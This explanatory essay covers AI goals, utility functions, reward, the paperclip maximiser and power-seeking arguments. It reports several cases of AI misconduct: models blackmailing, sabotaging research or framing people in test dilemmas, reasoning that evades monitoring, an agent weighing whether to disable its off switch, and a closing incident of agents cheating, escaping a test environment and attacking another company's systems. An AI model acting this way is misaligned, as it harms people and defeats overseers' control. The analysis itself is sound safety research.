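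The examples changed the map's location among the network's internal numbers but did not make it more accurate. To test whether the model was using the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the information about the grid and measured how much the probability the model gave to the correct answer fell. They compared this with the drop from erasing an equally large but unrelated part of the network's activity. In their main tests, on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the extra drop from erasing the map was larger when the model had seen worked examples. They caution that the models also learned shortcuts from the examples, such as ruling out certain answers, so greater use of the map explains only part of the improvement.

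Matsutani and colleagues say a network has a world model only if researchers can recover some property of the world from the network and that property affects its predictions. This is a sensible standard for comparing a network with the idealised agent, whose every decision depends on the probabilities in its world model. In their experiments, whether a model used what it had learned depended on how the prompt was written. The definition is still too weak to describe the idealised agent's world model, because it covers only the fixed layout of a world and not how the world responds to actions.

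### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can look for a utility function by asking a model to make choices, without examining its internals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, since a model may favour whichever comes first. They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices.

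Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose a diamond has an average utility of 2, a ruby 1 and a piece of glass 0, all with a spread of 1. The model should choose the diamond over the ruby 76% of the time, the ruby over the glass 76% of the time, and the diamond over the glass 92% of the time. If it usually chose the glass over the diamond instead, no values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would fit all three results.

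Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made choices that fitted a utility function better and were less often cyclic, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They concluded that language models develop value systems of their own as they improve, and that developers may need to control these values directly instead of only correcting the models' behaviour.

This is more informative than fitting a utility function to an agent's whole history, because utility here depends only on the outcomes described in the questions. But the method requires the model to choose, so it can hide incomplete preferences. Suppose Thornley's agent picks at random between the wedding album and the Fabergé egg, whether or not a dollar is added to the egg, but almost always picks the egg with a dollar over the plain egg. The formula can fit these choices very closely by giving the album a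 very large spread, even though no single utility function represents the agent's preferences.

A good fit also doesn't show that the network calculates utilities, because a model that had learned which answers people tend to give could produce the same choices.

Later work on Anthropic's Claude models suggests that the values a model expresses depend on the role it is playing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research. It behaved badly much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

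A diamond maximiser would make the same choice whatever anyone called it, unless the name affected how many diamonds it could make. One could still describe the model with a utility function by adding the name to the inputs, but each such addition makes the function easier to fit and less useful for predicting what the model will do in a new situation. It may be more accurate to attribute preferences to the characters a model can play. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

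### Systems built with both parts

Some AI systems have a world model and a separate component that scores its predictions. Liu and colleagues mention three early examples: World Models (2018), PlaNet (2019) and Dreamer (2019). Each learns a compact description of its surroundings from images and predicts how that description will change.

In Dreamer, one network turns each image into a latent state $s_t$, another predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a third predicts reward from the state:

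$$s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \hat{r}_t = R(s_t)$$

Dreamer and PlaNet resemble the idealised agent much more closely than a language model does. Dreamer can predict the rewards from a sequence of actions and add them up without taking the actions. It uses these simulated sequences to train the part that chooses its actions, whereas PlaNet searches for a good sequence each time it has to act.

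Their reward predictor still differs from a diamond maximiser's utility function because it learns to forecast a signal. Suppose the robot with the camera worked this way, and its reward came from a program that checked the picture for a diamond. If the robot had tried covering the lens with a photograph of a diamond during training, the predictor would have learned that this state brings a reward of 1, and the robot would plan to do it again. If it had never tried this, the training data wouldn't determine what the predictor returned for a covered lens. Defining the score over latent states therefore doesn't protect against sensor tampering if the score was learned from sensor readings.

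The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a related design in 2022. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The agent looks for the actions with the lowest cost, which is equivalent to maximising a utility function equal to the negative of the cost. The designers fix part of the cost, and the rest is a learned estimate of the future values of that fixed part.

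| System | World model | What scores the predicted states |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond maximiser | A model with a variable for diamonds | A fixed utility function |
| Dreamer | A network trained to predict the next latent state | A network trained to predict reward |
| LeCun's proposal | A trained module | A fixed cost, plus a trained estimate of future cost |
| Language model | Whatever training has produced in the network | Whatever training has produced in the same network |

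LeCun's fixed cost is the closest of these to a utility function that someone writes and installs. It also brings back the problem of ontology identification, because the perception module learns its own representation of the world. A cost attached to something simple, such as a low battery, avoids this problem but offers little help in specifying a goal about diamonds.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that systems of this type have an advantage in reasoning about cause and effect, because the action is a separate input to the model. The system can predict what would happen if it took an action, rather than what usually accompanies that action. The paper adds that this doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model trained only on observations can still mistake a coincidence for a cause.

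### Reward in training and reward as a goal

Many language models also receive rewards during training, and it is tempting to infer that they want reward, as AIXI does. Alex Turner, whose story about training an agent to like diamonds appeared earlier, argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow. In the simplest training methods, reward is a number that determines how much to change the network:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

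Here $\theta$ stands for the network's settings, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ controls the size of each step. Applying the formula makes rewarded actions more likely.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to build a diamond or wait. It builds one and receives a reward of 1. With the simplest possible network and $\eta = 1$, the probability that it builds next time rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. The robot doesn't need a concept of reward for this to happen. If it has never covered its camera, training has never made that action more likely, even though the reward would have been just as high. Turner thinks that reward shapes the network's computations, and that its eventual goals depend on which computations led to the rewarded actions.

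One objection is that Turner's account of training describes only some systems. Dreamer has a component that predicts reward, and it chooses actions based on those predictions, so predicted reward is its target. Another objection is that the account may not be reassuring even if it is correct. A capable model trained on thousands of tasks might do best by working out how each task will be scored and aiming for a high score. Training would then reinforce the habit of thinking about scores, and the model could come to pursue reward. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, but it shows that concluding a network pursues reward requires evidence about what it has learned, not just the fact that it was trained with rewards.

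An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues illustrates how much the reasons behind an action can matter. They began with Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved badly in 22% of a set of fictional dilemmas that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation, and the rate fell only to 15%. Training on another set, in which the AI also resisted but reasoned more about its ethics and values, reduced the rate to about 3%. The training was mostly imitation of written examples rather than training by reward, though Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same dilemmas with rewards and seen similar effects.

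### How far trained values carry over

The idealised agent applies one utility function in every situation. Suppose an AI gives some weight to finishing its task and some to avoiding dishonesty, and training increases the second weight. The AI should then become less willing to falsify a report, deceive a customer or cheat in a game, even if it was trained only on reports. If its behaviour changes only in situations like those it was trained on, a single weight on avoiding dishonesty is a poor explanation of that behaviour.

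Kutasov and colleagues saw both patterns. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test eventually reduced bad behaviour on the test to about 1%, but it didn't improve results on separate, broader audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas instead of facing them itself, worked as well on the test and also improved the audit results. This depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of bad behaviour on the test was 19%.

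Other material very unlike the test also helped. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave admirably, reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. The benefit of the documents lasted through later training with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues did most of this work on small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out situations in which Claude would still cause harm.

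Seven months later, a summary from another team at Anthropic was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had chosen their best methods from many that worked less well. Broad effects therefore seem possible, but developers can't rely on getting them.

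Narrow effects are evidence against a single utility function, but not proof. An AI with one fixed goal might learn to recognise the situations in which it had been corrected and behave well only there, which would change its beliefs but not its utility function. Partly for this reason, Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train a model on something close to the test, since the test then stops detecting the problem even if the problem remains.

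A single utility function would produce broad effects, but so could a model's idea of a character. If a model has learned what sort of character Claude is, advice, documents and stories could all change its picture of that character, and its behaviour would change wherever it played the part. This would also account for the effect of the AI's name, which is harder to explain with a single utility function.

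Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that examples of good behaviour do not fully determine a model's values. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents that discussed how the model was meant to behave. Two models trained on different documents could then go through identical alignment training and come out with different values. The examples in the alignment training were consistent with both sets of values, and the earlier documents determined which set each model learned. Soares raised the same problem about Turner's story of an agent trained to like diamonds.

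Some corrections fall between the two extremes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A tendency to deceive thus seems general enough for developers to reduce it across many situations. This is equally compatible with a utility function that gives weight to honesty and with a collection of separate tendencies that each cover a fairly wide range of cases.

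Behavioural tests may not settle which description is right, and models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how they reason. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into monitoring the network's internal activity directly. If a present-day model does contain something like a utility function, researchers will probably have to find it in that internal activity.

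## When is the paperclip maximiser an illustration, and when is it a prediction?

No AI system that researchers have examined is a paperclip maximiser. Whether that counts against the example depends on what it was for, and writers have used it for several purposes since 2003.

### From an arbitrary goal to a factory

Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips on a futurists' mailing list in March 2003, and Nick Bostrom used them in a conference paper the same year. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the example twice. The first is in a list of ways a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in nearly every field, might differ from people. Bostrom claims there that a superintelligence could exist whose only goal was arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as it could, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He thinks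 this is "perfectly possible".

Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake when they design a goal system, and the resulting machine turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom gives no probability for this. He calls the paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and concludes that people should develop superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

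The version in which the AI manages a factory came later, in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its final goal is to maximise paperclip production. Bostrom also considers a more modest goal, making exactly one million paperclips, and argues that it wouldn't help much. Suppose the AI has made a million and is 99.9999% sure of its count. A recount that raised this to 99.99999% would increase the probability that it has met its goal by only 0.0000009, but nothing else has any value to it, so it keeps building better ways to count.

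The book also addresses the objection that such a clever machine would know nobody wanted this. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," Bostrom writes, but its goal would still be the one in its code. The essay *Varieties of doom* argues, against Bostrom, that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. A commenter replied that the quoted passage seems to say the opposite of what the essay's argument needs. Still, the timing matters because if a machine understands people while it is still weak, its developers might use that understanding to set its goal. Bostrom had suggested something like this in 2003, when he proposed asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request.

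### Squiggles

According to the historical note in LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky later said he meant a failure in which people try to give an AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another. The resulting goal looks completely arbitrary to them, such as making tiny molecules of a certain shape. Giving the AI a better order wouldn't prevent this, because the order never becomes its goal. LessWrong changed the name partly because many readers had concluded that the danger lay in giving a machine a silly order.

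| Version | How the AI gets its goal | What the example was meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003, first use | Left open | A superintelligence need not have humanlike motives |
| Bostrom 2003, second use | Programmers make a mistake | Designers have to get the top goal right |
| Bostrom 2014 | Someone gives it to a factory AI | A harmless-sounding goal can use up everything |
| Yudkowsky's later account | The AI's internal processes settle on it | People may fail to install the goal they chose |

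Yudkowsky uses the squiggles both as an illustration and as a guess about the future. In an online discussion in 2024, he wrote that their size and simplicity don't matter to the argument, and that giant mechanical clocks would do as well. The argument needs only a result that is worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. But he also gave a reason to expect small objects. If each object scores one point, an AI gets the most points from its resources by making each one as small as possible. When another participant asked how likely this was, Yudkowsky said he had never thought about it before and guessed that a quarter of uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said the figure, which his policy argument doesn't depend on, might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

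In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun questions whether the result would be worthless, and suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich".

### Two claims about possible agents

The paperclip maximiser illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist, from a strong form, that the existence of such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing its goal. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

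Some moral realists, who believe there are moral facts to discover, think that being able to imagine a paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist. Perhaps a superintelligence would likewise work out that paperclips aren't worth making. But valuing paperclips needn't make its predictions any worse, as rejecting evolution does for predictions about fossils. And as with Totschnig's argument about unsupported goals, it might accept the conclusion without acting on it. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could surpass people at moral thinking, but still regards its motives as the designers' choice.

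The other claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals share the same useful means. Staying alive, gathering resources and protecting one's goals from change would help with making paperclips, making diamonds or curing cancer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. People proved the hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026, and the AI did not take over the Earth's resources. The story was wrong as a forecast about the first machine to manage the proof, but it still works as an illustration because it concerns a machine whose only goal is the proof.

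Both claims lead to the paperclip story only if the agent has a stable goal. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or spend five days building a machine that makes 30 a day for the other five. The machine yields 150 paperclips instead of 100. But suppose the agent thinks its goal may change after day five, in which case it would make no more paperclips. If $p$ is the probability that the goal lasts, the agent can expect $150p$ paperclips from building the machine and $50 + 50p$ from starting at once, so building the machine is better only if $p$ is above 0.5.

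An agent that foresaw a change to its goals would have a reason to prevent it, which is why goal preservation is on the list of useful means. Bostrom's 2003 argument for goal preservation applies only to a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clearly identified top goal. He notes that people may not have a top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them. He saw the argument as a reason to build a superintelligence with such a structure, since a friendly one would then stay friendly.

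### What the forecast needs

A paperclip maximiser could be possible, and power could be useful to it, even if nobody ever builds one. Predicting a catastrophe requires at least four more premises: training produces something close to a maximiser, its goal survives changes of ontology, it is capable of overpowering people, and nobody corrects it in time. If each had a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be about 41%.

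In 2024, Richard Ngo set out an argument, without endorsing it, that training could produce a maximiser. Intelligent systems compress what they know into simpler forms. The simplest goals may be those that apply everywhere and add up a score for many separate things, such as the number of squiggles. Developers would penalise an AI for making squiggles during training, but an AI that understood its situation might behave well to gain their trust. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its goals, so the pressure towards simplicity could keep reshaping them without anyone noticing.

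Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that training goes wrong in small ways. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model knew the right answer, which Bostrom's factory AI might know too, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do.

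Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has also criticised arguments of this kind as too clean and theoretical, though he doesn't rule out that AI might seek power. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Defenders answer that the outcome for people depends on whether the AI gives enough weight to human welfare, not on how many goals it has. They argue that an AI that wanted to fill the universe with sixteen kinds of thing would leave no more room for people than one that wanted a single kind.

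LessWrong presents it as settled that the maximiser would keep its goal, whereas Totschnig expects a new ontology to force it to reinterpret the goal. By Ngo's argument, the catastrophe may happen even if the goal changes. Utilitarians reflect on honesty, dignity and kindness and come to see them all as ways to increase welfare. In everyday life they behave much as before, but some of them conclude that the best universe would be full of whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. An AI might simplify its values in the same way and end up with something people would find even less appealing. A replacement goal that leaves people out could therefore be enough for catastrophe. But the forecast is then less specific, because nobody can say what the AI will want.

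As a prediction, the paperclip maximiser requires an AI capable enough to take over. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and that the last step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Thorstad has argued elsewhere against such a sudden jump. LessWrong's page describes a route that doesn't need a sudden jump, in which AI already runs so much of society that a system of fairly ordinary ability can take over the rest.

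The paperclip maximiser thought experiment assumes that nobody corrects the AI. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that developers can address one of Yudkowsky's worries by simply not rewarding AIs for bad actions. A reader pointed out that this assumes developers are trying to make their AI safe. Paul Christiano, who has compared training to animal breeding, thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, those humans would probably have stayed friendly up to roughly the present range of human ability, and might have stopped being friendly only well beyond it. If training works similarly, developers would have a period in which corrections work, but those corrections might not work on a superintelligence.

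### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power instead of telling stories about it. Thorstad's paper, which follows his 2024 working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is mainly a reply to them. Power might help with many goals even if not many agents would pursue it. And agents might pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity, which is what a catastrophe requires. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

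In the best-known theorem, Alex Turner and colleagues (2021) show that keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the possible states. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can either shut down or settle in one of nine other states. If all ten rewards are different, shutdown has the highest reward in a tenth of the arrangements, and the agent avoids shutdown in the rest. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

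Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 81 states and there are nine outside, entering is the better choice under 90% of the arrangements. The reasoning used to predict that agents would resist shutdown therefore implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. If that were right, designers could make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

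The second answer is surely better. No matter how large Dreamland was, a paperclip maximiser would stay out, because there are no paperclips there. But we know this from the maximiser's goal, and the theorem was supposed to work without our knowing it.

Thorstad's other main objection is that we can learn little about the agents anyone is likely to build by shuffling rewards. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four values, three quarters of the arrangements favour a crime. But his upbringing didn't pick his values at random, so this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out as he did. Training doesn't pick an AI's values at random either. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't establish that training will reliably teach the values developers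 want. Thorstad bases that claim on his more optimistic view of what advanced AI would learn.

An online critic had also found narrower limits in the theorem. The theorem generally doesn't cover environments that involve chance, or situations in which the agent can undo an action.

### How much does an unknown goal predict?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the existing theorems assume too much, and defends a more general version of the claim. He considers an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are unknown, and says that one option gives it more power than another if it leaves open every gamble the other does and more. The option that gives more power is then never worse for the agent, whatever its goals. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because an agent that survives could do nothing and let events go as they would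 have after its death. So does free information, because the agent can ignore it.

Few real choices are so simple. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and two options. Option A lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the others equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will choose A, because A guarantees a good result and B gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome will choose B, because B gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome and A gives only 1/3. Tarsney proves that, without more knowledge of an agent's goals, no measure of power can both rank every such pair of options and predict which one the agent is more likely to choose.

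The prediction becomes firmer as absolute power becomes more attainable. No position would be better for an agent than being able to bring about any outcome it liked, so it might accept large risks to get there. In a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for such power and attempts to gain it have serious downsides, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an AI will do. Tarsney isn't sure that alignment will be hard, but he notes that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

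The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. He argues that randomly chosen desires create only biases towards certain choices, and that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage for any agent whose goal persists, so the argument doesn't have to assume that goals are chosen at random. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Suppose people have a 2% chance of stopping an agent before it finishes a task worth 1. Disabling the off switch would gain it 0.02. If the attempt also carried an expected loss of 0.05, because people might notice and punish it, the agent would leave the switch alone.

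### A story and its ending

Yudkowsky and Soares put their forecast in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which they describe in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, as "an illustration of how the future could go". They point out that every detail is a chance to be wrong. They also expect the real future to contain so many strange events that a faithful account would be hard to believe, so their version is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They are confident only about the ending: "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable."

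Yudkowsky presents the diamond maximiser very differently, as an open research problem about an agent nobody could build. Its failure shows that researchers don't know how to specify a goal. The book also argues that developers will build a superintelligence without that knowledge if nobody stops them.

Yudkowsky and Soares sketch other ways the story could begin. Researchers might find a better method of long-term memory, or progress might stall for years until someone discovers a new algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI would spread gradually through the economy while people patched each problem as it arose, until on an otherwise ordinary day the AIs together became able to push people aside.

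Having many routes makes the forecast less dependent on any one of them, but every route on the list needs AIs that want something people don't, that become powerful enough to get it, and that nobody has managed to correct. Adding more routes doesn't make those premises more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the case depends on the book's earlier arguments. They invite unconvinced readers to write their own detailed stories, and say the optimistic ones tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Most of their critics dispute that these assumptions are unrealistic.

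Another complaint is that no evidence could count against such a prediction before it was too late. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A prediction that specifies only the final outcome does make few claims about the years before it. But its premises are easier to test, since researchers can study whether training gives models the goals developers intended and whether corrections last.

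### One source of forecasts among several

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has defended thought experiments as one way among others to predict AI. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) starts from the observation that larger models often acquire abilities nobody designed, some of which will be missed by anyone who only extends present trends. Eight days later, in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, he worked through one thought experiment in detail and argued that taking such exercises seriously often reveals future risks.

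Steinhardt then put numbers on his view in *Anchor weights for ML*. He gives present machine-learning systems a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Evolution, the economy, humans and a few others get 0.5 or less, so thought experiments have a little under a fifth of the total. He thinks it would also be defensible to give thought experiments twice the weight of present systems, but not to give either one five times the weight of the other. He thinks many people implicitly hold one of those extremes. If a hypothesis comes from one of his three main sources and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

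A commenter objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems may resemble humans in only some respects. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements are better, but thought the numbers exposed differences that people usually leave unstated. The commenter's point applies well to the paperclip maximiser, which may be a good guide to the means an AI will find useful but a poor guide to what the AI will want.

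In 2026, OpenAI's agents took a test whose tasks were, by accident, impossible to solve honestly. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the incident. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, was struck by how often the agents sought abilities that might be generally useful, such as better internet access, without a specific plan for using them. Some agents also gave up their own environments to pass information to others, which an agent would do only if it valued its survival as a means rather than as an end. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident supports instrumental convergence without showing that training had given any of them a permanent goal.
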